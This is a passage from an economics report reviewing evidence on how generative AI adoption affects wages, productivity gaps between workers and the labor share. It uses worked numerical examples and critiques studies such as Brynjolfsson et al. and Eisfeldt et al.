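Before 2023, workers with one standard deviation more exposure had pay growth about 0.8 percentage points a year faster. From 2023, this advantage fell to about 0.4 points. The advantage for workers in industries with more job postings asking for AI skills also shrank, from about 1.8 points to about a quarter of a point.

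Exposed workers' pay was therefore still growing slightly faster than other workers' pay. But their advantage before 2023 cannot be an effect of ChatGPT. An accountant's pay usually rises more steeply over a career than a cleaner's, with or without AI. The shrinking of the advantage is more informative than the fact that it remains, and is consistent with the fall in starting pay. Demand for office workers may have weakened for other reasons, although Ahn and Carollo controlled for the number of vacancies per job seeker in each occupation.

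Among people who stayed with their employer, the advantage of exposed workers fell from 0.65 points to about 0.15. People in exposed occupations who changed employers got larger raises relative to stayers after 2022 than before, although this result is only marginally significant. In industries where employers asked for AI skills more often, people who changed employers lost the advantage they had before.

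Ahn and Carollo also found that job switching had fallen most among the most exposed workers, which agrees with the Revelio results. Fewer moves can slow pay growth even if movers and stayers each get the same raises as before. If 20% of workers change jobs each year for a 10% raise and the rest stay for a 3% raise, the average raise is 4.4%. If only 14% change jobs, the average falls to 4.0%.

### A study that found higher earnings

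Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, used the same household survey up to August 2025 and found that weekly earnings in exposed occupations rose by an average of $89 in 2010 prices, while unemployment rose by only 0.2 percentage points. They counted an occupation as exposed if people had used Claude for an above-median share of its tasks. They compared each exposed occupation with a weighted mix of less exposed ones, chosen to match its path before ChatGPT.

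Chen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that AI made workers more productive and employers paid them more as a result. But two features of the data could produce a similar gain.

Some of the measured rise in pay in exposed occupations could come from a change in how the survey records high earners. Until April 2024, it recorded anyone who earned more than $2,884 a week as earning exactly that. Since then, it has recorded top earners as earning the average for the top 3%. Suppose 8% of workers in an exposed occupation earn more than $2,884, nobody in the comparison occupations does, and the recorded figure for those workers rises to $4,500. The exposed occupation's average then rises by $129 a week, or about $89 in 2010 prices, without anyone earning more. Earnings in exposed occupations did rise sharply in 2024 and 2025, when the change would have affected the data.

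Another limitation is that the study measures pay gains in dollars. Workers in exposed occupations earn more to begin with, so the same percentage raise gives them more dollars. If exposed workers earn $1,000 a week and others earn $600, a 10% raise gives exposed workers $100 and the others $60. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI raised pay in exposed occupations.

### Apollo's estimate

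Edlich and Slok (2026), of the investment firm Apollo, reached the opposite conclusion in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. They compared 321 of the roughly 800 US occupations from 2015 to 2025, measuring exposure by the share of an occupation's tasks that people had done with Claude. They report that real wage growth in highly exposed occupations fell by 6.7% after ChatGPT's release, with no significant effect on employment.

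Edlich and Slok estimate that pay in 2023 to 2025 was, on average, 6.7% below where it would otherwise have been. This is a gap in the level of pay, not a change in its growth rate. If growth had been 6.7 points slower each year, pay would have been about 19% lower after three years. If the gap opened evenly over the three years, growth slowed by about 3.3 points a year.

It is also unclear which occupations the 6.7% figure describes. Edlich and Slok define high exposure as a score of at least 0.5, but their equation uses the score itself. They also report estimates for blue-collar occupations, which are unlikely to include any that score above 0.5. If they used the score, 6.7% is the difference in pay between an occupation where people use Claude for none of the tasks and one where they use it for all of them. The highest score in the data is 0.745. On that reading, an occupation that scored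 0.5 would pay only about 2.2% less than the average occupation, which scored 0.17.

Only 11 occupations count as highly exposed, including computer programmers, customer service representatives and financial analysts, according to Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026). With so few occupations, other changes that affected pay in some of them, such as the end of the technology hiring boom, could affect the result. Axios also points out that data center construction has increased demand for electricians and construction workers, which may have raised pay in the comparison group of occupations with low exposure. If so, pay in exposed jobs would fall behind even if AI had no effect on it. This bias matters less for the Revelio and employer survey results of Azar and colleagues, because they left out the construction industry.

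The results for smaller groups are even less reliable. Edlich and Slok estimate a 24.3% fall in pay for service occupations, which include waiters, childcare workers and police officers. Chatbots seem unlikely to have cut pay in these jobs by that much, and the estimate rests on only 239 yearly observations. They advise caution with this figure but still include it in their abstract.

Edlich and Slok call slower pay growth "wage compression" and suggest that firms are using it to capture the gains from AI. Economists normally use the term for a narrowing of the pay gap between workers. Edlich and Slok's results instead suggest that the gap widened, with a fall of 10.7% in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations and no significant change in the highest-paid quarter. They have no data on firms' productivity or profits, so they cannot show that firms captured any gains.

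### Why some studies find higher pay

AI's measured effect on pay depends partly on whether researchers compare firms or jobs. Suppose two firms each spend half their payroll on technicians, who are barely exposed to AI, and half on copywriters, who are highly exposed. One firm adopts AI, grows, and raises technicians' pay more than copywriters'.

| Raise | Technicians | Copywriters | Whole firm |
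|---|---|---|---|
| Firm that adopts AI | 4% | 1% | 2.5% |
| Firm that does not | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Comparing the two firms shows that adoption raised pay by half a point, while comparing jobs inside the adopting firm shows that pay in exposed work fell 3 points behind. The BIS study compared firms and found higher wages at European adopters. Johnston and Makridis compared industries across US states and also found wage gains. Azar and colleagues compared jobs within firms in the Revelio data, an approach that cancels out any raise a firm gives to everyone.

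Studies also differ in how they treat workers who change jobs. Johnston and Makridis found that much of the wage gain came from workers moving into better-paid jobs. A study of starting pay in a fixed set of jobs would miss that gain, because a worker's move from a $50,000 job to a $60,000 job doesn't change what either job pays.

Lower starting pay also takes time to affect average pay. If a firm replaces 15% of its staff in a year and pays the newcomers 10% less than the people they replace, average pay falls by only 1.5%. Humlum and Vestergaard's null result for earnings in Denmark excludes only effects larger than 2%, so the pay of new hires there could still have fallen substantially.

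None of the studies of pay in exposed jobs measured value added, so they cannot show what happened to the labor share. If half of a firm's payroll goes to highly exposed jobs and AI lowers pay in those jobs by 4.9%, the wage bill falls by about 2.5%. A labor share of 60% would then become 58.5% if value added is unchanged. The share would fall less if value added also fell, for example because customers paid less for work that a chatbot can draft.

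## Worker productivity gains and narrower gaps between workers

Several experiments have found that AI tools help the least skilled workers most, which has raised hopes that AI will narrow pay gaps. But a narrower gap in output, which economists call productivity compression, does not always bring a narrower gap in pay, which they call wage compression. The labor share can fall whether or not either one happens.

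### Customer support and writing

The best-known evidence comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond 2023, published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2025) covers 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American business software company. An assistant that used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, suggested replies that agents could send, edit or ignore. The company introduced the assistant mainly in the fall of 2020 and the following winter. Because the company had few trainers and a limited budget, agents received the assistant at different times, so the study could compare those who had it with those who did not.

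The tool raised the number of issues an agent resolved per hour by 15%, from about 2.0 to 2.3. The weakest fifth of agents improved by 36%. The speed of the strongest fifth did not change significantly, and the quality of their work fell slightly. New agents with the tool performed as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six.

The AI company gave extra weight to top performers' conversations when training the system, so the assistant probably passed their methods on to other agents. Agents also seem to have learned from it, since those who had used it for some months still finished chats faster during outages than they had before it arrived. However, outages were rare and the estimates are noisy.

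Managers chose who received the tool first, and those agents were already resolving more issues than others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared each agent with their own earlier record. The gain was at least as large when they used the date an agent's team first got access, which individual agents could not influence. Agents' natural recovery after a few bad months could also have explained some of the gain, but the data showed no strong sign of this.

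Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found a similar pattern in writing. They gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks typical of their occupations and let a randomly chosen half use ChatGPT. Average time fell by 40%, quality rose by 18% and the gap between workers narrowed, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang on the productivity effects of LLMs* (2023). The experiment tested an early version of ChatGPT on single tasks that weren't part of the participants' actual jobs, so it shows how fast people can write with AI but not how much more a firm would produce.

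### A randomized trial at Alibaba

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the customer support test with random assignment. The researchers worked with the Chinese company Alibaba, which gave some of the agents on its shopping site Taobao an assistant that diagnosed customers' problems and proposed solutions. Most of these problems were simple, such as refunds and returns.

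Agents with the assistant finished chats sooner and received better ratings, but customers came back with the same problem within three days about as often as before. Agents with the lowest earlier ratings improved the most. Among the top fifth of agents, ratings fell and more customers came back. Agents at Alibaba handle several chats at once, and top performers who used the assistant spent longer away from each chat and replied more slowly in its later stages.

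Random assignment makes this study stronger evidence than the earlier one that the assistant narrows productivity gaps between agents, because any improvement weak agents would have made anyway would also appear in the group without the assistant. But part of the narrowing came from the best agents doing worse, which does not benefit the firm or its customers.

All three experiments tested tools that help a person do a task, including an assistant Alibaba developed in 2023. The results may not hold for AI systems that do whole tasks on their own, since there is no weak human agent to help when a system handles the entire chat. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that firms could respond to novices' improved performance by hiring more novices or by trying to build systems that replace them.

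### When stronger workers gain more

Whether AI narrows output gaps between workers depends on which skills it replaces. In *Generative AI in the Labor Market*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2025) divide work into generic tasks, which AI can do, and nuanced tasks, which it cannot. People who are slow at the generic tasks gain the most from handing them over to AI. But if a job needs both kinds of work and one cannot make up for the other, people who are better at the nuanced tasks gain more.

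Suppose two analysts write reports that require drafting and judgment, and AI cuts the drafting to one hour for both.

| Where the analysts differ | Analyst | Hours per report before | Hours with AI | More reports per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Stronger | 4 drafting + 4 judgment | 1 + 4 | 60% |
| Drafting | Weaker | 8 drafting + 4 judgment | 1 + 4 | 140% |
| Judgment | Stronger | 4 drafting + 2 judgment | 1 + 2 | 100% |
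| Judgment | Weaker | 4 drafting + 6 judgment | 1 + 6 | 43% |

AI removes the whole difference between the analysts in the first pair. In the second pair, judgment takes up most of the remaining time and the stronger analyst's lead grows. Customer support with standard procedures is probably closer to the first pair, and legal advice or software design may be closer to the second.

AI can also narrow gaps within an occupation while widening them between occupations. In a 2025 US survey by Bick and colleagues, 63% of people in computer and mathematical jobs used generative AI at work, compared with 27% in office and administrative jobs and 19% in personal services. Workers in occupations that spent a larger share of their work time using AI also reported saving more time. Computer jobs pay more than personal services, so this pattern favors people who already earn more.

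### How output gaps can narrow while the labor share falls

Suppose a firm employs two support agents. The stronger one contributes 100 to the firm's value added and earns 60. The weaker one contributes 60 and earns 36. The labor share is 96 divided by 160, or 60%. An AI tool then raises the weaker agent's output by 30%, to 78, and leaves the stronger agent's output unchanged. The firm can sell the extra output at the same price.

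| | Output of weaker agent | Pay of stronger agent | Pay of weaker agent | Weaker agent's pay relative to stronger | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60 | 60 | 36 | 60% | 60.0% |
| Pay stays the same | 78 | 60 | 36 | 60% | 53.9% |
| Weaker agent gets a 30% raise | 78 | 60 | 46.8 | 78% | 60.0% |
| Firm cuts the stronger agent's pay | 78 | 50 | 36 | 72% | 48.3% |

The output gap narrows by the same amount in the last three rows. If pay stays the same, the pay gap does not narrow and the whole gain goes to the firm. If the firm raises the weaker agent's pay, the pay gap narrows and the labor share stays at 60%. If it instead cuts the stronger agent's pay, perhaps because software now supplies skills that were once scarce, the pay gap also narrows, but the labor share falls the most. A narrower pay gap is therefore not evidence that workers received the gains.

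Bonuses could automatically pass some of the gain on to workers. Managers at the American software company estimated that performance bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's pay. If bonuses were 30% of pay and rose in proportion to issues resolved, the weakest fifth of agents would earn about 11% more for resolving 36% more issues. This would narrow the pay gap with the strongest agents, but the firm would still keep most of the gain, and it could also raise the targets. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on individual pay, so they could not test these effects.

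Many of the agents worked for outsourcing firms rather than the software company. If those firms passed on the gain as lower fees, the software company's labor share would drop even if its own payroll stayed the same, as it does when a firm spends less on freelancers.

### Whether pay gaps have narrowed

There is little direct evidence that pay gaps narrowed in firms that adopted AI. The closest comes from *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Employee Pay in the United Kingdom* (Schulz, Valizade and colleagues, 2025), which combined a 2023 survey of about 5,500 employees with a survey of 2,001 employers. Employees who used AI more were paid more, and the difference was largest among people with few or no qualifications who used it most or all of the time.

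This is a correlation from one point in time, and a warehouse that gives its staff advanced equipment may pay better for other reasons. Schulz and colleagues also counted robots and automated machines as AI. They could not link employees to their own employers, so they matched each person with the average for employers of similar size in the same industry and region. The study therefore does not show pay gaps narrowing inside any one firm.

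American studies of exposure to AI more often suggest wider gaps between workers. Azar and colleagues' results suggest a wider gap between senior and junior staff, and Johnston and Makridis's results suggest a wider gap between college graduates and other workers. These studies did not observe which firms used AI, so they are not a direct test either.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reports that payroll records so far show changes mainly in employment rather than base pay. This makes average pay gaps harder to compare, because a firm that hires fewer junior workers can appear to have a narrower gap without changing anyone's pay.

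A pay gap may also open between people who use AI and those who don't. Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) describes a survey of 1,005 US workers in which people who had adopted AI earned more than those who resisted it. But in Denmark, chatbot users already earned more than non-users before ChatGPT existed, so such a gap does not show that AI raised pay.

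Simulations don't settle the question. In Bick and colleagues' preliminary model, generative AI raises the variance of wages (a measure of inequality) by 0.9%, about equally within and between occupations. In the six occupations that use AI most, wages fall 1% on average for about half of workers and rise 5% for the other half. Higher output lowers the pay for each unit of work, but heavy AI users produce enough more to earn more overall. The model has no capital and assumes that workers receive everything they produce, so it cannot show a fall in the labor share. *Who Adopts Matters*, a later preprint on wage compression, also relies on a simulation using Bick and colleagues' survey data rather than on observed pay.

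### Highly paid occupations in firms that adopt AI

Firms can also change the mix of jobs they offer. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, using data on listed US companies from 2010 to 2023, so their results mostly concern earlier AI such as forecasting and fraud detection. They used résumés to find employees who built AI applications, then measured how closely each application matched the tasks of the company's other staff. One example in their slides on the study is JP Morgan, whose AI models for lending risk overlap with the reports that credit analysts write.

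Within a company, employment fell in occupations where AI overlapped with more of the work, which were often well paid. Over five years, employment in occupations near the 90th percentile of pay fell by about 3% relative to the lowest-paid ones. The fall would have been larger if AI had affected all tasks equally. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) illustrate why with two examples. A tool that files expense reports gives academic economists more time for research, whereas automatic telephone switching took over most of what operators did and left them little else to do.

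Lower demand for well-paid occupations puts downward pressure on their pay relative to other jobs in the same firm, which could narrow pay gaps between occupations. This is an inference, because Hampole and colleagues measured employment rather than pay. They also left out computer and mathematical occupations, whose staff often build the AI. Those jobs pay well and may have grown, so the total shift away from high-paying jobs could be smaller than they found.

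Across all the companies, however, the best-paid occupations gained employment share, by about 3% over five years at the very top. Companies that adopted AI already employed more highly paid people, and they grew faster. Suppose a bank and a restaurant chain each have 1,000 employees, with 700 in well-paid jobs at the bank and 100 at the chain. The bank adopts AI and grows to 1,100 employees, while its share of well-paid jobs falls from 70% to 68%, or 748 jobs. If the restaurant chain stays the same, the share of well-paid jobs across both employers rises from 40% to 40.4%.

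A one-standard-deviation increase in AI adoption raised a company's revenue by about 9.7% and its employment by 6.8% over five years. Revenue per employee therefore rose about 2.7%, so labor's share of revenue would have stayed constant only if average pay rose by the same percentage. Profits grew roughly in line with sales, which suggests that owners' share of revenue did not increase much.

Fast-growing companies may adopt more AI, which could distort the estimates, so Hampole and colleagues predicted each company's adoption from the universities where it used to recruit. If a university later produced many AI specialists, companies that had long hired its graduates could adopt AI more cheaply. The estimates shrank only slightly when the researchers left out the 50 universities and 50 companies with the most AI workers, along with high-tech industries.

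The results may not apply to generative AI. Legal occupations gained 7.6% in employment share, partly because AI at the time could do little legal work. Today's systems can draft contracts and summarize cases, so the same method might now show a loss.

### From faster tasks to a firm's accounts

A 40% time saving on a writing task implies 67% more tasks per hour, but few people write all day. If such tasks take up 10% of the working week, the saving is 4% of the week. Users in Bick and colleagues' survey estimated that generative AI saved them 5.6% of their hours. About 35% of workers used it at work, so the saving across all workers was about 2% of hours.

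Firms do not always turn the time saved by generative AI into output they can sell. At a software company, for example, the number of customers who need help usually limits how much work support agents can do. If the number of chats stays the same, a 15% rise in chats per hour means that agents could do the work in 13% fewer hours. The company might cut staff, answer customers faster or give agents more time between chats. Only cutting staff would directly lower the wage bill, and the effect would be small. If support agents accounted for 5% of payroll, a 13% cut in their hours would reduce payroll by 0.65%, and a labor share of 60% would fall to 59.6%.

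Other gains are hard to see in revenue. Better ratings at Alibaba may keep some customers loyal, but the trial did not measure sales. At the American software company, fewer new agents quit after they got the tool. Industry estimates put the cost of replacing an agent at $10,000 to $20,000, so this gain could appear as lower hiring and training costs rather than more output.

Using the tool well also took time. Agents followed only 38% of the AI's suggestions on average, and those who followed the fewest at first increased their use by more than half within five months. A firm that wants larger gains may have to retrain staff, change who handles which customers and connect the AI to its other software. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots changed people's tasks well before they had any measurable effect on earnings or hours.

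Early in adoption, a firm pays for AI before it earns much from it. If a firm with value added of 100 and a wage bill of 60 spends 1 on AI subscriptions and its sales do not change, value added falls to 99 and the labor share rises to 60.6%. If value added later rises to 104 and the wage bill stays at 60, the share drops to 57.7%. A study that ends in the first year could therefore report a rise in the labor share at a firm where it later falls.

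## Testing the claim that all the gains go to capital

Some people fear that the owners of capital will receive everything that AI adds to the economy. Economists more often make a weaker claim. Writing in ProMarket, Makridis and Johnston argued that even where AI raises output and employment, the gains flow "largely to capital". Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, expects AI to speed up the fall in the labor share, because it draws investment into data centers, which employ few people. Applied to firms that adopt AI, the strong claim rests on four premises:

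1. Adoption raises the value that firms produce.
2. Their wage bill does not rise.
3. The whole difference becomes the adopting firm's profit.
4. This lasts.

The claim that all the gains go to capital holds only if all four conditions are met. If adoption adds no value, there is no gain to divide, and if the wage bill rises, workers may have received part of the gain.

### Whether adopting firms produce more value

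The BIS study of European firms found that adoption raised output per worker by 4%, which is the best evidence that adopting firms produce more. The main objection to that conclusion is that people who finish their work faster may not do more of it.

Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025 for the Bank of Korea. About 37% had used generative AI for work in the previous week. Suh and Oh asked these users how AI had changed the time their main tasks took and how much they now produced, with their output before AI set at 100. Working time had fallen by an average of 3.8% among users, or 1.4% across all workers.

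Users who saved more time did not report a larger rise in output (the correlation was 0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that workers took the gain mainly as leisure on the job, which rose by 1.3 percentage points as a share of users' time at work. They attribute this to many salaried employees having a fixed amount of work and little reason to do more when they finish early. Users who saved time were also more satisfied with their jobs, even after Suh and Oh accounted for changes in output.

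The correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds. It would also be zero if AI had raised everyone's output by 5%, regardless of how much time each person saved. Workers can only guess at their own output, and errors in those guesses push the correlation toward zero. The extra leisure is only about a third of the time saved, so much of the rest probably went to other tasks, as it did among Danish chatbot users. Employers may also claim the saved time. Fortune's *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong* (2026) reports that companies are not giving the hours back to workers.

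Workers who keep the time AI saves them receive a gain that is not included in the labor share. Someone who earns $50,000 for 2,000 hours and spends 1.3% of those hours resting instead of working gains 26 hours a year, worth $650 at their hourly pay. Payroll and sales stay the same. If the employer pays for the AI tool, the owners are slightly worse off.

### Whether the wage bill rises

Danish payroll records support the premise that the wage bill does not rise, since pay did not respond to adoption and small adopters hired fewer people. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues, 2024) found signs of the same thing at listed American companies, and also studied those companies' profits and share prices.

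Eisfeldt and colleagues measured how exposed each company's workforce was to generative AI, not whether the company used it. They had an OpenAI model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, score 19,265 tasks from a US database of occupations. A task scored 1 if ChatGPT could at least halve the time it took, 0.5 if software built on such models could do so, and 0 otherwise. About 14% of tasks scored 1 and 22% scored 0.5. They then averaged the scores within each of 923 occupations, and averaged the occupations within each company, weighted by how many people it employed in each. The average score of the 2,518 companies was 0.35. Among the 100 largest, IBM scored highest, and Walmart, Starbucks and McDonald's were near the bottom.

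After ChatGPT's release, job postings fell about 8% for each standard deviation of exposure, relative to less exposed occupations. Companies with one standard deviation more exposure cut postings for highly exposed jobs by 11%, but had cut employment in those jobs by only 0.6% by the end of 2023. If such jobs made up half of a company's payroll, the wage bill would fall by 0.3%, which would lower a labor share of 60% to 59.8%.

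The result for pay is less certain than the paper's introduction suggests. The paper reports a 0.6% fall in hourly pay for each standard deviation of exposure, but the estimate is not statistically significant.

The averages combine opposite estimates for two kinds of task. The database separates an occupation's core tasks, such as correcting errors for a proofreader, from supplemental ones, such as preparing maintenance manuals for an architect. The estimates imply 14% fewer postings and 1.4% lower pay for an occupation exposed only through its core tasks, but about 8% more postings and higher pay for one exposed only through its supplemental tasks.

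The posting data start only in January 2022, which makes it hard to separate an effect of ChatGPT from the decline that had already begun that year. Eisfeldt and colleagues also compared occupations within the same company, which rules out a general decline at exposed companies as the explanation, but not a slump in office jobs everywhere. Dessaint (2025), in *Discussion of “Generative AI and Firm Values”*, argued that counting a task as exposed when AI halves the time it takes may pick out the tasks where AI is likely to replace people, so the result may partly follow from how exposure is measured.

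More recent data cover AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by operating other software. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, measured companies' exposure to agents by how closely their share prices moved with growth in agent use on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to hundreds of AI models. After Anthropic released a more capable version of its coding agent, Claude Code, in September 2025, companies with one standard deviation more exposure had 4.7% lower growth in job postings over six months. The difference was concentrated in non-senior jobs, and advertised pay did not fall.

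But a company that advertises fewer jobs may not have a smaller wage bill, because it may also lose fewer people. Johnston and Makridis found that the whole wage bill rose in state industries more exposed to AI. Their evidence that AI caused the growth is weak, but it is equally hard to show that AI caused the fall in postings. The premise may be true of many established companies without being true in general.

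### Profits and share prices

To find out who investors thought would gain, Eisfeldt and colleagues sorted companies into five groups by exposure to generative AI and compared their stock returns from November 30, 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to December 14. Shares in the most exposed group returned about 0.45% a day more than those in the least exposed, or almost 5% more over the two weeks. The gap had not been opening before the release, and it had not closed three months later.

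The gap was about as large within industries, and it remained when Eisfeldt and colleagues excluded technology and professional services companies. One standard deviation more exposure was associated with a gain of 1.7 percentage points, or 1.4 points after they accounted for companies that sell AI products. The gain was larger at companies with a lot of data, which makes AI tools more useful and is hard for rivals to copy.

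Profits moved in the same direction. For each standard deviation of exposure, analysts raised their forecasts of 2023 earnings per share by 2.6%, and quarterly gross profit rose by 0.13% of a company's assets. Neither forecast nor reported revenue changed significantly. Eisfeldt and colleagues conclude that investors expected companies to save money by replacing labor.

A saving of this kind transfers income from workers to owners without adding value. A firm with sales of 150, purchases of 50 and a wage bill of 60 has 40 left for its owners and other claims. If it cuts the wage bill by 1 and sells as much as before, value added stays at 100, the owners' part rises to 41 and the labor share falls from 60% to 59%. The economy as a whole gains only if the people the firm no longer employs produce something elsewhere.

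The profit evidence has gaps. Gross profit is calculated before subtracting much of the pay of office staff, where AI should save the most. Dessaint pointed out that the cost of AI is still unclear, and that the estimates oddly imply that helping workers with their supplemental tasks makes a company less valuable, when it should do the opposite. By the paper's coefficients, exposure starts to lower a company's value once supplemental tasks account for about a fifth of that exposure. Rice and Guerrini found higher margins at companies that adopted AI, but that estimate failed its pre-trend test.

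A higher share price also reflects investors' forecast of future profits, not income that owners have already received. Suppose a company will earn 5 next year, and investors want a return of 7% and expect profits to grow 2% a year. Its shares are then worth 100, or 5 divided by the 5% difference. If investors come to expect growth of 2.24%, the shares are worth 105. The price has risen by a year's profit before the company has earned more or cut anyone's pay. An owner who sells at 105 receives the gain from the buyer, who now bears the risk that the forecast is wrong.

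Forecasts can reverse. Software shares slumped in early February 2026 after Anthropic released tools that automate work in several industries, and the selling began with legal and data companies, according to Axios' *The AI disruption in software is here* (2026). ABN AMRO's *Software stocks tumble as investors hit AI panic button* reports that shares in data companies such as S&P Global and Moody's fell by 15% to 35% in a month. Eisfeldt and colleagues had ranked S&P Global among the most exposed large companies. By April 9 an index of companies that rent out software had fallen almost 40% since the start of the year, according to Bloomberg's *Software Slumps Anew With Growth Hopes ‘Dashed on the Rocks’* (2026).

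If AI can do a company's work, the company can save on staff, but its customers may also stop paying for that work. Investors seem to have focused mostly on the savings in 2022 and on the risk of losing customers in 2026. The slump also reflected investors' expectations about the future. ABN AMRO noted that forecasts of software companies' revenue and earnings for 2026 were still solid.

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, used share prices from 2024 to April 2026 to estimate which occupations investors expected to benefit from AI. Existing scores of how much of an occupation's work AI can do explained less than 2% of the differences between occupations in these estimates. Investors therefore no longer seem to value companies more highly just because AI could take over many of their tasks.

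### Customers, AI suppliers and workers

A firm whose wage bill stays flat does not necessarily keep the gain from AI. Suppose AI lets the firm in the earlier example produce output worth 4 more at its old prices, and the wage bill stays at 60.

| What happens to the gain | Sales | Purchases | Left after pay | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adoption | 150 | 50 | 40 | 60.0% |
| Firm keeps all of it | 154 | 50 | 44 | 57.7% |
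| AI supplier charges 1 | 154 | 51 | 43 | 58.3% |
| AI supplier charges 1, and lower prices give customers 2 | 152 | 51 | 41 | 59.4% |
| AI supplier charges 1, and workers take the saved time as rest | 150 | 51 | 39 | 60.6% |

Workers' pay is the same in every row, but the owners' result ranges from a loss of 1 to a gain of 4. We therefore can't conclude from flat pay alone that profits rose.

Few studies measure how much of the gain goes to customers. Prices grew more slowly in the US industries that use AI most, although the inflation of 2022 may explain that. In a survey cited in *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), 32% of respondents reported that their organization had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build the software itself with AI coding agents. In these cases the customer gains and the software company loses a sale. These losses do not yet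 show in US investment totals, where purchased software has continued to gain share.

People who use chatbots directly also gain. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all such tools for a month for an amount between $1 and $500. Users required about $124 on average, but the median was about $11, so a minority accounts for most of the value. Across 115 million users, the total value is $172 billion a year, compared with the main providers' worldwide consumer revenue of $14.2 billion in 2025. A later survey for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* raised the estimate to $183 billion.

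The choices were hypothetical, and people may choose differently with real money. The estimate also covers chatbot users, only about half of whom use chatbots for work, rather than customers of firms that adopt AI. It is good evidence that the owners of AI companies don't receive all the benefits of AI, but little evidence of how an adopting firm divides its own gain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an older estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators kept only about 3% of the social returns to major technological advances. The rest includes the profits of other companies that used the inventions, so it did not all go to workers.

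AI suppliers are a different case, because much of what they receive is also capital income. A fee that lowers an adopter's profit becomes revenue for an AI company, which spends part of it on chips, electricity and staff. How much suppliers can charge depends on competition. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) studies investors' responses to two models from Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3. It proposes that open-weight models, which companies can download and run themselves, shift profits between companies in the AI supply chain without reducing total profits. If so, cheaper models would leave more of the gain with adopters, but not necessarily with their workers.

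### Whether the gains last

ChatGPT is only four years old, so nobody can yet observe whether adopters keep their gains for long. The rise in share prices in 2022 shows that investors expected them to. If the gains lasted only one year, that year's profit would have to double to raise the price of shares worth 20 times annual profit by 5%. Eisfeldt and colleagues make the same assumption, writing that their argument requires that competitors do not erode the gains and that workers do not capture them. They cite research showing that employers have power over pay and that competition between American companies has weakened.

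The argument against this claim is that rivals can buy the same tools, and each firm can then cut prices to win customers until the gain is gone. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* gives the example of computers, which do an enormous amount of work but take up only a tiny part of household budgets because computing has become so cheap. Data that rivals lack may protect some companies, but the slump in the shares of S&P Global and other data companies suggests that investors doubt that this protection is strong.

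Capital as a whole could keep the gains even if no single adopter does. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) notes that in the standard models of automation and growth, the labor share falls toward zero if automation goes far enough. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* explains why this did not happen before. Hammers lose value when there are too few hands to use them, so as owners accumulated capital, labor became scarcer relative to capital and wages rose. Accumulating capital would no longer make labor scarce in this way if machines could also do the work of the hands.

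Albrecht replies in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that the labor share would vanish only if capital always earned more than its replacement cost plus the return savers demand for waiting, no matter how much capital people had built. That is hard to sustain if anything else needed for production, such as land, is scarce. Rapid progress also makes last year's AI chips obsolete, so their owners have to earn enough to cover that loss. These arguments concern very advanced automation, and evidence from today's adopters can't settle them.

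### A lower labor share with higher pay

Owners can take most of a gain while workers still earn more than before. Total pay is output multiplied by the labor share, so it rises if output grows proportionally more than the share shrinks:

Break-even labor share = old labor share / (1 + growth in output)

If output rises 4%, the labor share can fall from 60% to 57.7% before total pay falls. In *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* on Marginal Revolution, the economist Alex Tabarrok applies the same calculation to the whole economy over ten years. In his baseline without AI, output per person grows 2% a year and the labor share stays at 60%. The last column of the table shows the labor share at which workers as a group would earn as much as they would have without AI.

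| Scenario | Growth per year with AI | Labor share after ten years | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces few tasks | 2.1% | 56.6% | 59.4% |
| AI also creates new tasks for people | 4.1% | 51.4% | 48.9% |
| AI displaces three quarters of labor income | 10% | 22.9% | 28.2% |

Workers come out ahead only in the middle scenario. In the last one, Tabarrok calculates that a transfer of 5.3% of GDP would make up the difference, because the economy would be so much larger. The scenarios are assumptions, not forecasts, and workers lose if AI shrinks the labor share without adding much output.

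Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, go further and argue that a lower labor share can be the reason pay rises. The hourly wage equals the labor share times output per hour. Automation lowers the first but can raise the second, and the net effect depends on how much capital there is for each hour of work. In a simple version of their model:

Wage = labor share × (capital per hour)<sup>1 − labor share</sup>

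With 20 units of capital per hour:

| Labor share | Output per hour | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 33% | 7.4 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 11.0 | 2.2 |

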